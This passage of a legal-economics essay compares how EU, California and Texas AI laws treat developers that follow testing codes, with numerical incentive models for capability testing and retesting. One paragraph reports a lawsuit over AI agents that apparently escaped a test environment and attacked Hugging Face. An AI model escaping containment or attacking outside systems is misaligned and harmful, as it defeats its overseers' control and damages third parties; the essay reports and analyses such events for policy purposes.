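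The AI Act leaves open whether a broken commitment can increase a fine under Article 101. The Commission could cite this guidance as a precedent for an increase, but the precedent is only moderately strong. No published GDPR fine appears to have depended on adherence to a code. GDPR codes also have their own monitors and sanctions, such as suspension, while the EU Code has no monitor or sanctions of its own.

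Data protection is the closest of the five comparisons in one respect, because its standard also changes over time. The GDPR requires companies to take account of the state of the art when they choose security measures, so encryption that was adequate in 2018 may be inadequate now. But the GDPR also lets companies consider the cost of a measure, while Article 55 of the AI Act does not mention cost. The evidence differs as well. A company cannot plausibly deny a leak once hackers have published its customer file, but a developer can dispute what a score of 62 means and whether real attackers could reproduce the result.

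### Honest mistakes under California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which covers the most advanced AI models, requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and industry best practices, but the law doesn't require any particular standard. When the developer releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results.

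SB 53 addresses statements that turn out to be wrong. A developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk, but the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) exempts a statement "made in good faith" that was "reasonable under the circumstances". Lawmakers added this exemption during the bill's passage. According to a California Assembly analysis, they also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

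The developer is protected only if it was both sincere and reasonable. Suppose it wrote that its model posed no catastrophic risk from hacking because the model had solved only 30 exercises. The later result of 62 may show that the statement was false, but the developer is protected if it believed the statement and had tested competently. If it had tested for only one afternoon, it might have been sincere but not reasonable. Following the EU Code or another respected standard would help show that it was reasonable, although SB 53 does not give any standard that effect. If the developer repeated the statement after seeing the later result, it would find it hard to meet either condition.

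The exemption covers only statements. If the framework promised ten attempts at each exercise but staff allowed only one because they were short of time, the developer failed to follow its own framework, and good faith is no defence to that. Only the Attorney General can bring such a case, and could seek up to $1 million for each violation, depending on severity. The AI Act's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is much higher, at €600 million.

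A developer can lower this risk by promising less. It is harder to show that a developer broke a promise of "appropriate elicitation" than a promise of ten attempts. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework, but also called the wording ambiguous (Fortune, 2026). A better test of the model would not resolve this kind of dispute, because the disagreement is about what the company promised.

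Observers disagree about how well the state can check developers' claims. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes a system that trusts companies to design their own practices and gives government bodies the power to verify their claims. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a critique from the American advocacy group ARI, objects that the law has no way to verify that companies keep their commitments and no standard for how demanding those commitments must be. On dangerous capabilities, the critics' argument is stronger. SB 53 gives no agency the power to test a model, a power the AI Office has in Europe, so California would depend on outsiders or whistleblowers for a result like the 62.

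SB 53 contains one strong rule in favour of companies that follow a recognised standard. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting requirements are at least roughly as strict as California's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document is then "deemed in compliance" to the extent that it follows the document, but if it fails to meet the federal requirements, it violates SB 53. The rule covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents, so it does not protect a developer whose capability tests were wrong, even if the developer followed a federal testing standard.

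Complying with SB 53 also doesn't protect a company from California's older laws, because the act expressly leaves all other duties and remedies in place. On 16 November 2026 the state's Attorney General sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when its AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the case rests on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. The complaint alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents to investigators but had disclosed only 27 to the public. It seeks $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair competition law.

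In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI's spokesman said that California's suit singled out the company over a problem every major AI lab had identified. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that SB 53 did not cover the attack. Under the law's definition, a loss of control over a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury.

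SB 53's narrow scope also limits the comparison with European law. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight. The university's hacking exercises might mainly show that the model is good at helping human hackers, which Article 55 could cover and SB 53 would not. Compliance with SB 53 also generally depends on whether the developer was honest and kept its word. A developer with a weak but candid framework could satisfy SB 53 and still fall short of the state-of-the-art testing that EU law requires.

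### The Texas defence for companies that find their own violations

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act has been in force since 1 January 2026. As enacted in 2025, it protects a company from liability if the company discovers a violation through an internal review process while substantially complying with a recognised risk framework. One such framework is the latest version of the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Lawyers often describe the Act as protecting companies that follow NIST's risk framework, but a company must also have discovered the violation to use this defence.

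A company can also use this defence without following any framework if it discovers the violation through its own testing, including adversarial testing, or through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred. An email from the university could count as such feedback. A later result from outside might then protect the company, whereas under the other four laws such a result exposes it.

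Such a rule makes sense because a company would have a motive to stop looking for problems if every one it found could lead to a penalty. However, the text does not expressly require a company to fix what it finds. Another provision partly makes up for this by requiring the Attorney General, before suing, to notify the company and give it 60 days to cure the violation. A company that neither cures the violation nor has a defence faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it cannot cure, plus up to $40,000 for each day that a violation continues.

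Later evidence could still defeat the defence by showing that the company never carried out the review, or that it knew of the violation long before it claims to have discovered it. Because the law refers to the "latest" version of the NIST profile, a company that keeps following an old version after a new one appears may also lose its protection. This is a simple way to keep the protection from lasting longer than the document it depends on. In the EU's lawnmower case, by contrast, the manufacturer could rely on an outdated harmonised standard for more than two years.

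The Texas law would nevertheless help little in a dispute over a score of 62. It does not require developers to test for dangerous capabilities. Its main prohibitions concern purpose, such as developing an AI system that intentionally aims to encourage suicide or crime, so a model that turns out to be better at hacking than its developer believed does not violate them. The NIST profile is also a guide to managing risk and sets no maximum score, so a company can comply with it whatever its model can do. Courts have had little time to interpret the defence, and the legislature's next regular session begins in January 2027.

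## Should following a code protect a developer from penalties?

A developer that honestly follows a code should not be fined for missing a capability. It should still have to make the model safe, and it should lose its protection if it stops looking for capabilities it missed. Some companies have asked for more protection, and some critics would give less. Much of their disagreement is about incentives, because the threat of a fine affects how thoroughly a developer tests before release and how hard it looks for mistakes afterwards.

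### Fair notice and hindsight

Companies complain that they cannot tell in advance what the AI Act requires. In *The AIA Code of Practice*, a paper for the technology trade body CCIA, Padova and Thess (2024) called the Act's duties for model providers "extremely vague" and wanted the Code to give providers legal certainty. If a developer spends millions on the tests an official code describes, it can fairly object to a fine based on some other standard. The CCIA complained that the final Code still put a "disproportionate burden" on providers, although the Code was meant to clarify the law (IPWatchdog, *EU Publishes Code of Practice as Deadline for AI Act’s Provisions*, 2025).

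The fair notice argument is strong where a code is specific, as with the EU Code's example of 20 business days for testing, but weak for a developer that ignored a well-known elicitation method.

Industry has also lobbied against specific rules. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, asked for measures that were "outcome-oriented and less prescriptive". Companies can't have both that flexibility and protection from penalties, because a flexible code lets each developer choose its own methods, and somebody has to judge afterwards whether it chose well.

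That judgement may be unfair if the person making it already knows the outcome. Rachlinski (2012), in *A Positive Psychological Theory of Judging in Hindsight*, describes the familiar feeling of having "known all along" that something would happen. An official who has seen the university's score of 62 may find it hard to imagine how convincing the developer's score of 30 once looked.

According to Ben-Shahar (2005), in *How Liability Distorts Incentives of Manufacturers to Recall Products*, some American courts in product liability cases judge a design using everything known at the time of the trial, including facts that nobody knew when the company sold the product. A careful company can then lose anyway, so a rule meant to depend on fault becomes strict liability, or liability without fault.

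When a later test finds a dangerous capability that a developer missed, that is evidence that the developer tested carelessly. Suppose half of all developers test carelessly and miss the capability 30% of the time, while the other half test carefully and miss it 10% of the time. Three quarters of the developers that miss it will have tested carelessly. The later result is therefore a good reason to investigate, though one in four of the developers investigated would have done nothing wrong. Immunity from penalties would make this evidence useless. A less drastic way to protect careful developers is for the regulator to rerun the original test using only the methods available at the time.

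### Reasons to sign and reasons to look again

Signing the Code is voluntary, so companies need a reason to do it. Padova and Thess warned that without an effective incentive, providers would rely on their own compliance systems. They pointed to the GDPR, under which authorities had approved only two transnational and six national codes of conduct by August 2024. However, the legal observers they cite attribute the low numbers to the cost and slowness of the approval process, so the numbers do not show that stronger protection would have attracted more companies.

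Signing could even be a disadvantage if regulators mainly watch the companies that made promises. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, an article from early 2025, raised this concern and suggested a "safe harbor", a rule protecting signatories that try in good faith to keep their commitments. It also proposed that voluntary commitments going beyond the law should not lead to enforcement. The second proposal would change little for capability testing, because the Commission maintains that the Code adds nothing to the legal duties.

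More than 20 companies have signed the Code even though it doesn't give them immunity. Meta hasn't signed, but nobody knows whether immunity would have persuaded it to. The public also gains little if a company signs only to avoid penalties and doesn't improve its testing.

The argument about what happens after release is more persuasive. Ben-Shahar asked why manufacturers sometimes leave dangerous products on the market. One of his examples is Baycol, a cholesterol drug made by Bayer. Nobody had sued over it before Bayer recalled it, but nearly 15,000 lawsuits followed within a year. A recall prevents future injuries, and so future claims, but it also alerts past customers and their lawyers, and juries may treat it as a confession. A company that has sold a lot of the product may therefore delay a recall, and may avoid research that could show one is necessary.

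An AI developer could face the same choice. Suppose it has released a model and thinks there is a 20% chance that a new technique would raise the model's score above the danger level. A retest to find out would cost €2 million. If the capability is discovered, the developer expects a €60 million fine for its original test. Retesting therefore has an expected cost of €14 million (€2 million plus 20% of €60 million). If the developer does nothing, outsiders would discover the capability only half the time, so the expected cost is €6 million (10% of €60 million). A developer that cares only about money would not retest. If it faced no fine for a capability that it found and reported itself, retesting would cost €2 million and doing nothing would still have an expected cost of €6 million, so it would retest.

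Some evidence suggests that companies do behave this way. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on AI insurance, cites evidence from cyber insurance that companies suppress investigation findings to avoid creating proof of negligence. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) lists other reasons AI companies may withhold evaluation results from governments, including fear of leaks and damage to their reputation.

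A careful developer already has little to fear from a retest, because a fine requires intent or negligence. A developer that tested carelessly the first time has the most to fear. Waiving its fine would encourage a retest but also reward the poor original test.

Lawmakers can instead require developers to keep records and retest. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that developers have a strong incentive to manage risks well if they must document those risks and outsiders can examine the documents. Without such duties, developers have an incentive to avoid writing about dangers, and lawyers commonly advise companies to do this. The EU Code already requires records and updates. But a regulator cannot easily enforce a duty to retest when only the developer knows of a reason to. Some leniency for developers that report what they missed is therefore still worthwhile.

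### Minimum tests and ageing codes

Protection can encourage developers to do the least that earns it. Steven Shavell, a legal economist at Harvard, gave the classic analysis of this problem in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). In his model, firms can spend money to make accidents less likely. An accident at some firms would cause much more harm than at others. Each firm knows how much harm it could cause, but the regulator knows only how this varies across firms, so it has to set one standard for everyone. That standard is too strict for the least dangerous firms and too lenient for the most dangerous.

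Liability for harm lets each firm adjust its precautions to its own risk. It works less well if victims might not sue or the firm cannot pay for all the harm. Shavell's model supports combining liability with a minimum standard unless these problems are severe.

In his numerical example, an accident could cost from $10,000 to $100,000, depending on the firm. If the regulator relies on a standard alone, the best one requires each firm to spend $86.12 on precautions, although the most dangerous firm ought to spend about $92. If firms are also liable, each has $80,000 in assets, and victims sue 90% of the time, the best standard falls to $70. That standard affects only firms whose accidents would cost less than about $13,000, because liability leads the others to spend more, up to about $89. If meeting the standard protected firms from liability, the most dangerous ones could also cut their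 spending to $70.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) names four factors that determine whether liability or advance regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party can pay, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to run. The paper is about compensation for victims, not fines for inadequate testing, but it is still relevant because a fine can also give a developer a reason to do more than the minimum.

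For advanced AI, these factors favour using both rules in advance and penalties after the event. The developer usually knows its model best, which favours penalties. But an AI catastrophe could cost more than any developer could pay, and investigators might never trace an attack to a particular model, which favours rules. A capped fine could also fall short of the harm.

How much harm a compliance defence does also depends on what counts as compliance. Boyd and Ingberman (1995), in *Should ‘State of the Art’ Safety Be a Defense Against Liability?*, compared two ways for courts to define the state of the art, one based on what is technologically advanced and the other on what companies customarily do. When consumers know too little about a product's risks, the technological test improves safety in a broad range of situations. That favours the EU Code's definition, which goes beyond best practice.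 A defence based on industry custom would be riskier, because developers could keep the standard low by all testing poorly.

Companies and their critics agree that detailed codes go out of date quickly. Padova and Thess accept that specific rules could soon be outdated. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft* objected to a draft commitment to spend a set percentage of engineering hours on safety work, which it said could lock in current methods at the expense of better ones. Companies conclude that a code should let them choose their own methods. But this is also a reason to limit how long protection lasts, since attackers will move beyond the methods that were current when the experts wrote the code.

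### Who writes the code and who knows the model

Critics also distrust protection that companies may have helped to define. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief from the European Policy Centre think tank, reported that nearly 1,000 participants helped draft the Code, but that late concessions to industry led to accusations of regulatory capture. It cites the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, which found that companies had privileged access to meetings with the Commission and to special workshops. The final text lacked the whistleblower protections of earlier drafts.

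Some members of the European Parliament made a similar complaint in a letter, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*. They wrote that most providers had reportedly seen the full final draft, but that nobody had consulted Parliament about significant changes to it. They also alleged that the final Code had weaker provisions on assessing and reducing risks.

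Padova and Thess defend a strong role for industry. Under Article 56(3), the AI Office may invite providers to "participate" in drafting, whereas other groups may only "support" the process. Providers also have to carry out the commitments, and Padova and Thess argue that providers understand the technology best.

The evidence does not show that companies got everything they wanted. The final Code kept outside evaluations, the CCIA still thought it too burdensome, and Torchio and Goodger themselves called it an acceptable compromise. But immunity would make lobbying over the text more valuable to companies. Suppose they persuaded the drafters to require five attempts at each exercise instead of ten. That would already save them some testing costs, but with immunity it would also free them from penalties for every capability that only the other five attempts would have revealed.

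Another argument against immunity is that the developer knows its model better than outsiders do. Suppose its engineers know that the model hacks much better with a certain tool, which the code does not mention. If running the official test without that tool gave the developer full protection, it would have no financial reason to test the model with the tool.

A regulator can sometimes know more than a developer, and Shavell included this possibility in an extended version of his model. The AI Office receives reports from several companies and may learn of a testing method that one of them doesn't know. In that case, the Office should spread the method quickly through guidance. A developer that has received the guidance needs less protection, because it knows what to do.

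### How protection changes the choice of test

Suppose a hypothetical developer's model has one dangerous capability. Basic testing costs €1 million and misses 30% of such capabilities, thorough testing costs €5 million and misses 10%, and exhaustive testing costs €6 million and misses 2%. Someone later discovers half of the capabilities that testing misses, and the fine is €60 million.

The expected cost of each option is the cost of the test plus the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If the regulator fines every discovered miss, basic testing costs €1 million plus 30% × 50% × €60 million, or €10 million. In the table, a developer that does more than the code requires is also protected.

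| Test | Every discovered miss leads to a fine | Basic testing earns full protection | Protection requires thorough testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | €10 million | €1 million | €10 million |
| Thorough | €8 million | €5 million | €5 million |
| Exhaustive | €6.6 million | €6 million | €6 million |

Without protection from penalties, exhaustive testing is the developer's cheapest option. If basic testing earns full protection, the developer saves €5 million by doing only basic testing, and its chance of missing the capability rises from 2% to 30%. If protection requires thorough testing, that becomes the cheapest option.

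Even the more demanding rule may leave the public worse off. A developer that chooses thorough over exhaustive testing saves €1 million but raises the chance of a miss by eight percentage points. Society loses if a missed capability causes more than €12.5 million of harm on average. Lawmakers could avoid this by protecting only exhaustive testing, which would then cost the developer €6 million, compared with €10 million and €8 million for the others. But they would have to keep raising the requirement as methods improved.

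### What the example leaves out

The example ignores the AI Act's fault requirement. If everyone agreed that a competent developer would test thoroughly, only basic testing could lead to a fine, and the expected costs would be €10 million, €5 million and €6 million, the same as if a code protected thorough testing. When the standard of care is clear, the fault requirement already works much like a compliance defence.

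A developer that is unsure how much testing the law requires may test more to be safe. Suppose it knows that exhaustive testing would never count as negligent but fears that merely thorough testing might. Exhaustive testing becomes cheaper once the developer puts the chance that thorough testing would count as negligent above one third. The legal uncertainty that companies complain about can therefore improve testing, but it can also lead them to waste money on tests that add little.

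The developer can also make a miss less likely to be discovered by giving outside testers little access, publishing few details or replacing its models quickly. If this reduces the chance of discovery from 50% to 10%, the expected costs without legal protection fall to €2.8 million, €5.6 million and €6.12 million, and basic testing is cheapest. The fine would have to rise from €60 million to €300 million to restore the original incentives. A larger fine would also give the developer more reason to hide its mistakes, a problem that better access for outside testers avoids.

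The example assumes that the model certainly has a dangerous capability. If the developer puts the chance at only 20% and outsiders would discover half of all misses, it again expects costs of €2.8 million, €5.6 million and €6.12 million. If it finds the capability, it also has to pay for safeguards or delay its release, which makes weak tests even more attractive.

Customers may, however, give developers a reason to invest in safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a market in which businesses bear costs when the AI they use is unsafe, so its provider can charge them more for a safer version. In this market, competition among the businesses generally increases investment in safety. In practice, businesses would need some way to tell which AI models are safer.

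Nobody knows the real miss rates, so the example can show only which way protection pushes a developer, not how strongly. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models how well tests track AI dangers, but leaves identifying incentives that encourage low-quality auditing to future research.

### Full immunity

The broadest design would exempt every developer that follows the code from all penalties. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes something close to this for American lawsuits. The government would license private bodies to set safety standards and audit developers once a year. Nobody could sue a certified developer in tort (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) over a customer's misuse of its model. Ball argues that judges and juries without expertise would otherwise write the first standards for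 AI, and that almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable.

Under the proposal, a developer would lose its immunity if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if its private regulator withdrew the immunity because the developer had not met the standards. If the government revoked a negligent regulator's licence, every developer under that regulator would lose its immunity, which would give developers a reason to avoid lax regulators. But a certified developer that carelessly left out a useful test could still keep its immunity if the standards did not require the test and the omission was not grossly negligent.

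*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) makes an economic case for immunity in some industries. Because courts make mistakes, a company may decide not to sell a safe product for fear of being wrongly found negligent. Losing the product matters most when the public would gain much more from it than the company would and the government cannot subsidise it. Compliance should block claims entirely if the public benefit is large enough, and only reduce damages if it is smaller. By this reasoning, full protection might suit vaccines and other drugs but not airplanes.

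Immunity for following the EU Code would protect safe and unsafe developers alike, because each developer judges its own model and sends the AI Office a report. In Schwartzstein and Shleifer's model, by contrast, a regulator examines each company in advance and protects only those it judges safe. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* also warns against blanket immunity in exchange for certification, which it considers a cruder substitute for liability insurance. However, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* warns that auditing and fines could slow adoption by reducing profits, and some uses of AI may bring benefits as large as those of vaccines.

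### A rebuttable presumption

A weaker design would give a developer that followed the code a presumption of conformity, as harmonised standards already do. Its effect would depend on what the regulator had to prove to rebut it. The presumption would be worthless to the developer if the score of 62 were enough by itself, and almost as strong as immunity if the regulator had to show that the whole code was useless.

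ALEC's *Regulatory Compliance Congruity with Liability Act*, a model law from an American group that drafts bills for state legislators, comes close to granting immunity. One of its two options would create a presumption against liability for products that comply with government rules. A claimant would have to show clearly that the rules were "wholly inadequate" to protect the public from the harm, with exceptions for manufacturing flaws and misconduct during the regulatory process. It would be hard to call a testing code wholly inadequate if it caught most dangerous capabilities, so a developer could rely on it even if everyone knew of a better method.

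A fairer rule would let the regulator defeat the presumption by proving that a competent developer would have used a better method at the time. The regulator would still have to win fairly often to make thorough testing cheaper than basic testing. In the invented example, suppose basic testing earns a presumption and the regulator defeats it in a third of the cases in which someone discovers a miss. Basic testing would then be expected to cost €4 million, still less than the €5 million for thorough testing. Even if the presumption always held for thorough testing, the regulator would have to win more than 44% of the cases about basic testing to make thorough testing cheaper.

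Anyone challenging a presumption of conformity would find it hard to win if the developer had most of the evidence. Lawmakers could limit the presumption to developers that kept complete test logs and handed them over on request, so a developer that destroyed evidence would lose its protection.

### Protection from fines but not from corrective measures

Lawmakers could exempt from fines any developer that followed the code, but still let the regulator require safeguards or withdraw the model. The reasons for protecting developers are mainly reasons not to punish them. A developer may not have known about a better test, but users still need protection from the model.

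This design is close to how the AI Act already treats a developer that followed the Code and was not negligent. A formal rule would add certainty in borderline cases, such as when a method was published shortly before release. The rule should not cover a developer that hid results or ignored a danger its staff knew about.

The design also gives a developer little reason to test beyond the code if corrective measures are cheap. Suppose basic testing is enough to earn protection from fines, and corrective measures after a discovered miss cost the developer €20 million. The expected costs are then €4 million for basic testing, €6 million for thorough testing and €6.2 million for exhaustive testing. If the measures cost €50 million, perhaps because the developer has to withdraw a popular model, the expected costs are €8.5 million, €7.5 million and €6.5 million. Exhaustive testing has a lower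 expected cost than basic testing once the measures cost more than about €36 million. A developer with many customers may therefore test well even without the threat of a fine, but one that can fix its model cheaply will probably do only what the code requires.

### Protection that lapses

Protection could also depend on what the developer does after release. The developer would have to retest its model when testing methods materially improved, report the results and act on any that exceeded its danger level. If it failed to do any of these, it would lose its protection from the date it should have acted. Otherwise it would keep its protection for the original test, even if the retest proved that test wrong.

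*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, based on existing laws that reduce penalties for organisations that find their own violations through systematic audits. To benefit, an organisation must disclose a violation promptly and correct it, and some serious or bad-faith cases do not qualify.

Protection that lapses answers the objection that codes become outdated, because a developer could not rely on an old test indefinitely. The developer would also have much less reason to avoid a retest. But someone has to decide which new methods count. Researchers constantly publish new elicitation techniques, and no developer can try them all on every model it has released. The AI Office could publish a short list of important new methods twice a year and require a faster response to credible outside results such as the 62.

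A developer whose staff knew at release that the model could solve 62 exercises could also present this as a new discovery six months later and claim protection. The rule would therefore have to exclude anything the developer already knew, and investigators would need logs or whistleblowers to prove what it knew. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot fully recall the model, but it could still respond to a bad retest by warning the public and holding back further releases.

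If developers face lower fines for misses they report themselves, those fines must still be high enough to give them a reason to test well the first time. In the earlier retesting example, lowering the fine for a self-reported miss from €60 million to anything below €20 million would make the retest worthwhile. But if a developer knows that it will later retest, find every miss and pay the lower fine, a fine below about €18 million makes basic testing the cheapest option again, given the test costs and miss rates in the table's example. Only a fine between roughly €18 million and €20 million would encourage both good testing and honest retesting, and no regulator could target so narrow a range.

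The regulator can avoid this problem by making leniency depend on the quality of the first test. A developer whose original test met the code would pay no penalty for a miss it found and reported itself. A developer whose test fell short of it would get only a modest reduction in the penalty, so some careless developers would still have a reason not to look for misses.
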